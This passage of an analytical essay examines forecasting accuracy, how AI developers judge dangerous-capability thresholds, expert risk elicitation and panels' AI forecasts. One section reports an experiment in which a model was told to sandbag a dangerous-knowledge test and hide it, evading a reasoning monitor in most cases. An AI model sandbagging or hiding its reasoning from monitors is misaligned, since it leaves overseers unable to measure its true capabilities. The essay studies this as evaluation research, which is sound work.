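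Mandel also pointed out that the traders chose their questions, decided when to update and saw how their forecasts turned out. Report writers seldom have any of these advantages. The market therefore combined several methods, and nobody can tell which mattered.

The study also contains a small test of information, because the readers made personal forecasts before and after reading each report. Their forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could be due to chance. Forecasts that moved towards a report's conclusion got worse slightly more often than they improved, but 32 of the 37 forecasts that moved away from it improved. One reader started at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and ended at 25%. The reports explained what was driving events, and some readers seem to have used that explanation to reach a better conclusion than the report's.

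Mandel's figures suggest a larger benefit from reading, with the average Brier score falling from 0.194 to 0.150, but the 0.150 figure is doubtful. Mandel reports a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.355 for those scores. When scores on yes-or-no questions average 0.150, their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.357, and it reaches that limit only if every forecast is 0% or 100%. The readers are unlikely to have become that certain about almost every question.

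Both the reports and the market overestimated how often events would happen. Only 18 of the 99 events occurred. Eight of the 24 events that the reports seemed to put at around 70% occurred, as did four of the 15 that the market put there. Forecasting 30% for every event, without reading anything, would have given a Brier score of about 0.163. That is better than Mandel's averages for both the market and the reports, though the comparison is rough because his averages count a question once for each reader. Knowing how rarely such events happen might have improved accuracy more than switching from reports to a market.

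### Bias, information and noise

Researchers can also use tournament data to estimate whether an improvement came from better information or better judgement. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model for this purpose, BIN, which attributes forecasting error to bias, lack of information and noise.

The earlier formula for the expected Brier score gives the basic idea. Misjudgement adds the square of the gap between the forecast, q, and the warranted probability, p. Over many forecasts, the average of that square has two parts:

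average of (q − p)² = (average of q − p)² + variance of (q − p)

Bias is the average gap, and noise is the variance of the gaps. Suppose a forecaster is 30 percentage points too high on one question and 10 points too low on another. The average gap is 10 points, so bias adds 0.10², or 0.01, to the score. Each gap is 20 points from that average, so noise adds 0.20², or 0.04. Lowering every forecast by 10 points would remove the bias but leave the noise, which is four fifths of the combined 0.05. Removing both would leave p(1 − p), the uncertainty that only better information can reduce.

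Nobody observes p, so the BIN model uses the pattern of forecasts and outcomes over many questions. It assumes that each outcome depends on the sum of many signals. Forecasters pick up some of those signals, react to some things that have no bearing on the outcome, and may also have a general lean towards yes or no. If forecasts average 40% but only 25% of the events happen, the forecasters have a bias towards yes. The model counts variation in forecasts as information to the extent that forecasts tend to be higher for events that happen than for events that don't, and counts the rest as noise.

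Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the three methods that had done well in the tournaments: training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters. According to the abstract of *Bias, Information, Noise*, noise reduction contributed surprisingly consistently to all three.

| Method | Effect on noise | Effect on information and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Small reduction at all time horizons | No major effect |
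| Teams | Large reduction at all time horizons | More information on short-range questions, less bias on long-range ones |
| Superforecasters | Broadly as for teams | Broadly as for teams |

The table is based on a summary of the paper in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*. Lessons on base rates and overconfidence seem to have worked mainly by making people more consistent, rather than by removing bias. Slovic's handicappers, by contrast, contradicted themselves more as they received more variables.

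*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) applied the same model to ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex formulas also reduced bias and extracted more information.

These results favour structure, but the model measures information by its effect on forecasts, not by how much a forecaster has received. If an analyst ignores a decisive report on file until a colleague insists on discussing it, the forecast improves and the model records a gain in information, although the analyst has collected nothing new. A new report from the colleague would produce the same gain. The information that teams gained on short-range questions may therefore have come from sharing articles or from making better use of what members had already read.

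### Giving a language model a search engine

Researchers have been able to vary information and method separately by using language models. A model can answer the same question many times, with or without a search engine and with or without instructions on how to reason, and each attempt can start afresh. This is harder with people, because researchers can't easily stop them from reading the news or using their own methods.

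In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built an early system of this kind that searched for news articles, summarised them and averaged several forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting websites.

The AIA Forecaster, which the investment firm Bridgewater described in a 2025 technical report, goes further by letting the model choose each search based on what it has already found. In a live test on questions that nobody could yet answer, removing the search engine multiplied the system's Brier score by 3.6. With search, it scored 0.100 on 64 live questions, which implies a score of about 0.36 without it. That is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, and it requires many confident mistakes. Without search, a model has only its training data, which end some time before the question opens.

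Instructions on how to reason have made much less difference. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers (2025) tried 38 prompts on four models and found that most had a negligible effect. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, and telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made them considerably less accurate. Experiments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, also found that prompts built around Bayesian reasoning did badly. In another Metaculus experiment, an automatically optimised prompt beat the original in development but did worse in a live tournament, averaging 2.76 points a question compared with the original's 4.71.

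Other forms of structure have worked better. Most winning entries in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament for AI systems averaged several forecasts. Recalibration, which adjusts a system's probabilities to correct for past over- or underconfidence, improved Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in Metaculus's data. These gains are far smaller than the effect of search in the Bridgewater test.

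This result is not a clear win for information, because the two comparisons are not equally demanding. Without search, a model has no recent news, but without a prompt it can still draw on the reasoning its developers trained into it. Heuer's claim applies only once a forecaster has a minimum of information, which a model without search often lacks, so a fairer test would compare ten searches with one. The evidence on that is weaker. In a survey of 39 developers in the autumn tournament, systems that used more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42), but those developers may also have done other things better. Over three seasons, no single search service gave a consistent advantage.

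Tests on past questions can also exaggerate the value of search, because the search engine may return an article that gives away the answer. In one such test, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 against a superforecaster median of 0.111. Its developers found that leaks affected only 1.65% of search results, but the two scores are so close that even a few leaks could matter.

### Models against the best human forecasters

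ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others automatically from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. By October 2025, many AI models ranked above the median member of the public. The best model scored 0.101 on a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better, against 0.081 for superforecasters.

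Superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems in early 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. On the questions from prediction markets, their error score was about a third lower than the best AI system's. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Metaculus had similar results. Its team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though the lead in one could have been due to chance. In May 2026, the professionals were still ahead of every individual system on Metaculus's leaderboard.

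The superforecasters' lead may not last long. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI models would match them on ForecastBench around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The meaning of that result would still be open to dispute, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and new AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on how scores are adjusted for question difficulty. Good Judgment also reports a superforecaster's complaint that, with so many systems tested, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. And many of the questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data helps a great deal. Heuer would have called much of this work data-driven analysis, and the superforecasters' larger lead on market questions fits his distinction.

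### An experiment with four groups

A direct test with people would need four groups answering the same questions: one working as usual, one with an analytic aid, one with extra evidence, and one with both. Testing only one factor at a time can mislead. The table below rearranges scores from the earlier break-even case, assuming that forecasters ignore the new test unless they have the aid.

| Average Brier score | No extra evidence | Extra evidence |
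|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Aid | 0.233 | 0.165 |

Without the aid, the evidence appears useless. If an experiment gave the aid only to people who already had the evidence, researchers would attribute the whole improvement of 0.135 to the aid, although half of it depends on the evidence. Researchers need to compare all four groups to see that the aid and the evidence improve forecasts more together than separately.

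None of the human comparisons above included all four groups. Goldstein had three, and the two rows contained different kinds of people. In another study, 991 people forecast with the help of a language model, which made them 24% to 28% more accurate. But the model could supply facts as well as advice on reasoning.

The same forecasters could take part in more than one group, but people cannot unlearn a technique, so the researchers should randomly assign each person to work with or without the aid throughout. They could assign the evidence separately for each question, so that everyone receives an extra file on half the questions. People without the aid should spend as long on each question as people with it. The researchers would also have to stop everyone from looking things up, or the aid might work only by leading people to better sources.

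The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the aid improves the average Brier score by 0.02, about what an hour of training achieved in the Good Judgment Project, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, roughly what Mandel found for the analysts' market. The number of forecasts each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² / 0.02² ≈ 1,570

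Detecting an extra benefit of 0.02 from combining the aid with the evidence would take twice as many. These figures assume independent errors, but an unexpected outcome affects everyone who answers the same question, so the researchers would need many questions as well as many people.

The result could depend on which extra evidence forecasters receive, as the contrast between Slovic's handicappers and the Midway codebreakers suggests. A good trial would give some forecasters the next items on their own list of requests and others evidence that the researchers had selected because it could distinguish between the competing explanations.

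## How is it decided that an AI model has reached a dangerous capability?

An AI developer can often get evidence to decide between two explanations by writing a new test and running the model on it, but somebody must still judge what the results mean. The largest developers have tied precautions, such as delaying a model's release or halting its development, to capability thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the danger from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them even during development.

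| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
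| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

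The definitions leave these people a lot of discretion. For example, the Critical cyber threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" but doesn't specify how many. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an online forum, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objected that AI might greatly increase what human hackers can do long before it automates their work.

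### Three judgements

To apply a threshold, people must judge whether a test score is accurate, whether it shows the capability named in the threshold, and when a future model will cross it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, has examples of each judgment.

A model can score below its actual ability because it refuses to answer some questions. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, below OpenAI's cut-off of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. The difference is 16 questions, and Astra needed ten of them to pass. It got 38 of the other 44 right, so it probably could have passed, unless it refused the hardest questions.

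A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it sandbags unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect a model that sandbagged unprompted.

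Even an accurate score needs interpreting. The High threshold in biology is about what a novice could do with the model's help, but OpenAI's four automated tests compare the model's answers to questions about laboratory work with experts' answers. After the adjustment for refusals, Astra passed three of the four. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution and said that trials in real laboratories might change that conclusion. The tests are relevant only if OpenAI is right that novices fail mainly because they lack practical skills. In Heuer's terms, that belief is part of a mental model, and asking Astra more questions would not test it.

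People also have to choose the cut-offs. OpenAI based the cut-offs for three new tests of the Critical threshold in biology partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a protein affect its function. The cut-off is 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra's best score was 0.40. OpenAI did not report how much the experts disagreed. If they all suggested about 0.60, Astra is clearly below the cut-off, but if their answers ranged from 0.35 to 0.85, some of them would say it had already reached theirs.

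Predicting when a future model will cross a danger threshold is an ordinary forecast, and deciding whether an existing model has crossed one involves some of the same uncertainty. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's ability because better prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more. A model that fails a test today might therefore pass in three months with better software built around it. To prepare for a Critical model in biology, OpenAI brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for two days to discuss which obstacles such a model would have to overcome and which tests would give warning.

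### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of strong results on preliminary tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation.

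Both announcements defined Critical in essentially the same way as the 2025 framework, so OpenAI had not lowered the threshold. The August statement was a precaution. OpenAI immediately tightened its controls and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

A developer can reasonably take precautions well before it believes that a model is Critical. Suppose that unnecessary controls would cost C, that leaving a Critical model without them would cost L, and that the probability that the model is Critical is p. The controls are worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

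p > C / (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the developer should act at any probability above 10%. OpenAI could therefore have been right to impose controls in August, if it put the probability at 15%, and right to call the model Critical in September, if its estimate had risen to 85%. It published no probabilities, so nobody outside the company can tell how far its opinion moved. "Cannot rule out" is also one of the phrases that made the intelligence reports in Stastny and Lehner's study hard to turn into numbers.

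By September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and run more tests. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

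OpenAI's own security experts also had Astra try to break into a web browser and an operating system, both widely used and well protected. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

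The change between the two dates therefore came at least partly from new tests. It is unclear how much came from reinterpreting old results, because OpenAI did not date the individual tests and already had some expert assessments on 7 August.

The definition requires success against many hardened systems, but the published evidence shows success against only a few, along with many that were not fully hardened. OpenAI's experts tested Astra on well-protected systems but described only two. Irregular, a security company hired by OpenAI, tested a wider range. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

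OpenAI's conclusion is still reasonable, because a success shows that the model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. But the decision depended on how people interpreted "many" and "hardened", which a higher score on either set of tests would not have settled.

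The framework also gives developers a reason to delay classifying a model as Critical, because OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls. When it classified Astra as Critical in September, it also judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's announcements do not show that it delayed the classification until the safeguards were ready, but this would have been easier to check if an outside panel had estimated the probability that Astra was Critical in both months.

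### Asking the staff

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came to rely on its employees' opinions even more directly. Under the policy it followed in 2025, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out if a model scored below a cutoff on automated tests of research skills, but by November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached that cutoff. Anthropic therefore also surveyed 18 employees, mostly heavy users of its coding tool. None of them thought the model could do the whole job.

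By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Five had initially answered that it already could, or probably would within that time. When Anthropic contacted them, each either turned out to have had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

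It was sensible to ask the five people who said yes what they meant, since several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes. But the number of yeses could only fall, because the follow-up left out the other 11. If some of them had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. The IDEA protocol would have avoided this, because all 16 would have reconsidered their answers.

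A yes-or-no question also doesn't record how unsure respondents are. If each of the 16 had thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they might all have answered no. The result would have been zero out of 16, even though a company using OpenAI's August standard could not have ruled the capability out. The respondents also worked for the company whose product they were judging and used the same tools, so they may have shared blind spots. But they knew the job and the model better than almost anyone else, and an outside panel would have lacked that knowledge.

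### From a test score to an attacker's chances

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried a more formal way of estimating danger from test scores. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how much an AI model would help a criminal group attack a large company. The study covered one step of the attack, creating and deploying malicious software, and assumed that the group had completed the earlier steps and had full access to the model. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

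The experts based their estimates on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The measure of each puzzle's difficulty is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but no harder ones.

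The two-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each puzzle: 7.5 to read about it and make a private first estimate with brief reasons, 5 to discuss their group's estimates with a moderator, and 2.5 to make a second estimate. The researchers then averaged the second estimates.

The researchers invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two of those could not attend and two left after an hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, which left five experts for the harder puzzles.

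Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. The table shows their average second estimates for four of the puzzles, calculated from the individual answers, with the number of experts in brackets.

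| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% (4) | 27% (3) |
| 42 minutes | 42% (4) | 28% (3) |
| 123 minutes | 39% (3) | 30% (2) |
| 244 minutes | 58% (3) | 33% (2) |

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks involve many messy, connected problems, and that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence that a model could handle them. If the other steps in the attack stay the same, Group A's figure for the 244-minute puzzle implies that a successful attack is 2.3 times as likely as without AI, and Group B's implies that it is 1.3 times as likely.

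The groups may have differed partly by chance. Before any discussion of the 42-minute puzzle, Group A's private estimates already averaged 43% and Group B's averaged 27%. Discussion then brought the estimates within each group closer together, but the two groups never debated each other. The five experts' final estimates therefore provide less information than five independent estimates would.

Both groups saw the same test results, so more of them would not have resolved this disagreement. Murray and colleagues suggested that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements matter in the real world. They wrote that building more puzzles of this kind "won't help" and recommended uplift trials, which compare people working with and without an AI model on the same task. This is the pilot's strongest result, and it does not depend on the percentages being right.

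Those percentages may be unreliable for several reasons. The experts always went from easier puzzles to harder ones, as Slovic's handicappers went from less information to more, and some said they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time. They also disagreed about whether "can solve" meant once or consistently. The time a puzzle takes to solve can also be a misleading measure of its difficulty. Two of the three remaining experts in Group A gave a lower chance for the 123-minute puzzle than for the 42-minute one, and one of them explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious but required less creativity.

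Most importantly, the estimates cannot be checked against outcomes. Nobody knows how often such a group succeeds with a model of a given ability, or whether the 25% starting point was right. We therefore can't calculate Brier scores or tell which group's estimates were better calibrated. The pilot also had no comparison group that estimated the same chances without the protocol or without the test results, so it cannot show whether either improved accuracy.

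### Estimating a whole attack

SaferAI extended the approach in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for estimating the annual damage from a type of attack:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Divide each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
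3. Estimate these quantities without AI.
4. Choose the AI tests most relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change as models become able to solve harder tasks in those tests.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation, which draws thousands of possible values from the experts' ranges.

The new method fixes some of the pilot's problems. It defines "can solve" as succeeding at a task more than nine times out of ten. Experts give the full ranges that the IDEA protocol calls for, instead of a single number. They practise on calibration questions, and superforecasters challenge their reasoning. They also have much more time, but completing one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity.

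Because such people are scarce, Murray and colleagues also tried replacing them with a language model that answered as five invented security experts. The average of its answers closely followed the estimates of one of the two human groups in the pilot. Its estimates changed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the researchers used one cybersecurity test instead of another. But the five invented experts probably share most of the model's mistakes, and the two human groups disagreed with each other, so matching one of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

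To check human attention in a similar way, the researchers gave an expert reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that a careful expert can spot a badly wrong number, but the test involved one person and does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

The method relies mainly on standard tests because they are cheap and work on every new model. Murray and colleagues considered uplift trials and attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour more comprehensive, but both are expensive and soon out of date. They also warned that if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Adding more scenarios would not correct this, because they would all share the same error.

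The researchers acknowledged that comparing two sets of estimates cannot rule out that both are wrong. They proposed registering predictions before uplift trials begin, then checking them against the results. They also suggested looking for effects in records of real attacks. In one scenario, they predict that a certain kind of extortion will rise substantially once models master a particular test, enough that security companies should notice. Even then, the cause would be hard to identify because AI models and attacks are both changing quickly.

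## How well have expert panels forecast AI capabilities, and what did new measurements change?

SaferAI's idea of registering predictions and checking them against later results has some precedents. Most come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench and regularly surveys subject experts and superforecasters about AI. Its panels have usually underestimated how well AI models would do on tests. The few forecasts on record of how much the models help people with practical work have been too high.

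### A virology test

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Participants then re-estimated the risk for 13 hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert put it at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

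The panel expected most of the 13 advances to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. AI had probably also achieved another of the advances, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

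The survey's forecast dates were badly wrong, but it still helped researchers choose what to measure. Williams and colleagues compared current models with teams of virologists because the experts had said that this result would matter so much. A panel can be useful in this way even when it can't predict the answer. The codebreakers at Midway likewise first worked out which fact would settle their argument.

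The median answers also show how unlikely the experts thought early success was. The 1.5% estimate assumed that AI would match the virologists by early 2026. Suppose one person held both median views, gave this a probability of c, and put the risk of an epidemic at r if it did not happen. Then

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × r

Since r cannot be negative, c cannot exceed 20%. After o3's result, this person should have raised the estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%, unless other news gave reason to lower it. The real medians came from different people and may not be consistent with each other, but they imply that a single test result should have raised the experts' estimates severalfold.

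### Mathematics, exams and code

The institute used a more elaborate procedure in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months in 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters went through four stages of forecasting and debate. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to encourage both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

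By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that occurred, with figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

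| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters gave each of the four results a probability of about 20% or less. If the questions were independent, a calibrated group giving those probabilities would see all four results happen about once in 600 tries. The domain experts gave each result 43.5% or less, which raises that to about once in 28. But the questions were not independent, because faster progress in language models would improve all four results. The panel's record on AI is therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

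The superforecasters were less accurate than the domain experts on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the panel's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

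The tournament's participants overestimated progress in some technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

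The Forecasting Research Institute's white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the general public. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

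A reader's comment below that article gives a reason to discount the jump. The set contained only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20, and the forecast was about the best score by any model, so a lucky result from any of them would count. The score is still evidence that the median expert was too cautious, but it doesn't show by how much.

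### The length of task a model can complete

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the standing panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

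On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's forecast had come true with almost eight months to go. The experts and superforecasters were nearly right about the size of the next step but apparently expected it to take much longer.

Nobody can yet say how far off the panels' forecasts were. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the last update logged in METR's data as of 6 October was from 8 May. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR lacks the capacity to test every model promptly and may skip some, so the lack of a higher figure does not mean that progress has stopped.

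The measurements are also less precise than the forecasts. Metavert reports an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 170 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tasks and testing software, which raised the estimated 50% horizon by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, although neither model had changed. The gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours is therefore too small to count as an error.

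In the panel's longer-range forecasts, the median expert expected a model to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the 80% horizon doubled every 131 days, the rate METR estimated for the 50% horizon of models since 2023, it would rise from 3.1 hours to eight in about six months.

### Beginners in a laboratory

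Uplift trials instead measure how much a model helps somebody do a real task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with their biological safety filters turned off.

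Everyone worked alone for eight weeks, without instruction from the staff. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together represent the core steps in producing a virus. Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, as did four of the 77 with language models.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the median forecasts for superforecasters, virologists and the whole panel. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

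| | Success with internet only | Success with language models too | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Nearly all of these forecasts were too high, especially for the group with language models. If that group's true success rate had been 16%, as the median superforecaster expected, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been below 1 in 200. The superforecasters' forecast of 8% for the internet group was close to the result. The virologists knew the most about the work but were furthest from both success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, 17 people is a small sample.

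The benefit of language models was also smaller in percentage points than the panel expected. The difference between the groups was −1.4 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −9 to +6. This interval excludes both the 15-point gain implied by the whole panel's medians and the 8-point gain implied by the superforecasters' medians.

The trial is much less informative about the ratio, because at such low success rates even a doubling adds only a few percentage points. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes every forecast in the table. When they later combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists came closest to that estimate, but the researchers chose the model after seeing the data, so this is weak evidence for the virologists' judgement. Someone estimating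 how many beginners could produce a virus needs the success rates, while a developer deciding whether its model "significantly" helps beginners may care more about the ratio.

The trial team's inaccurate forecast of success rates weakened the measurement. The researchers chose the sample size by assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without language models and 40% with them. Because the actual success rates were low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With a more accurate forecast, the researchers would have known to recruit more people, allow more time or choose easier tasks.

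Language models did help with some of the work. In the group that had them, 69% completed the cell-culture task, compared with 55% of the internet group, and participants tended to get further in the other tasks. The benefit was much larger for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

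### What the laboratory result did to estimates of risk

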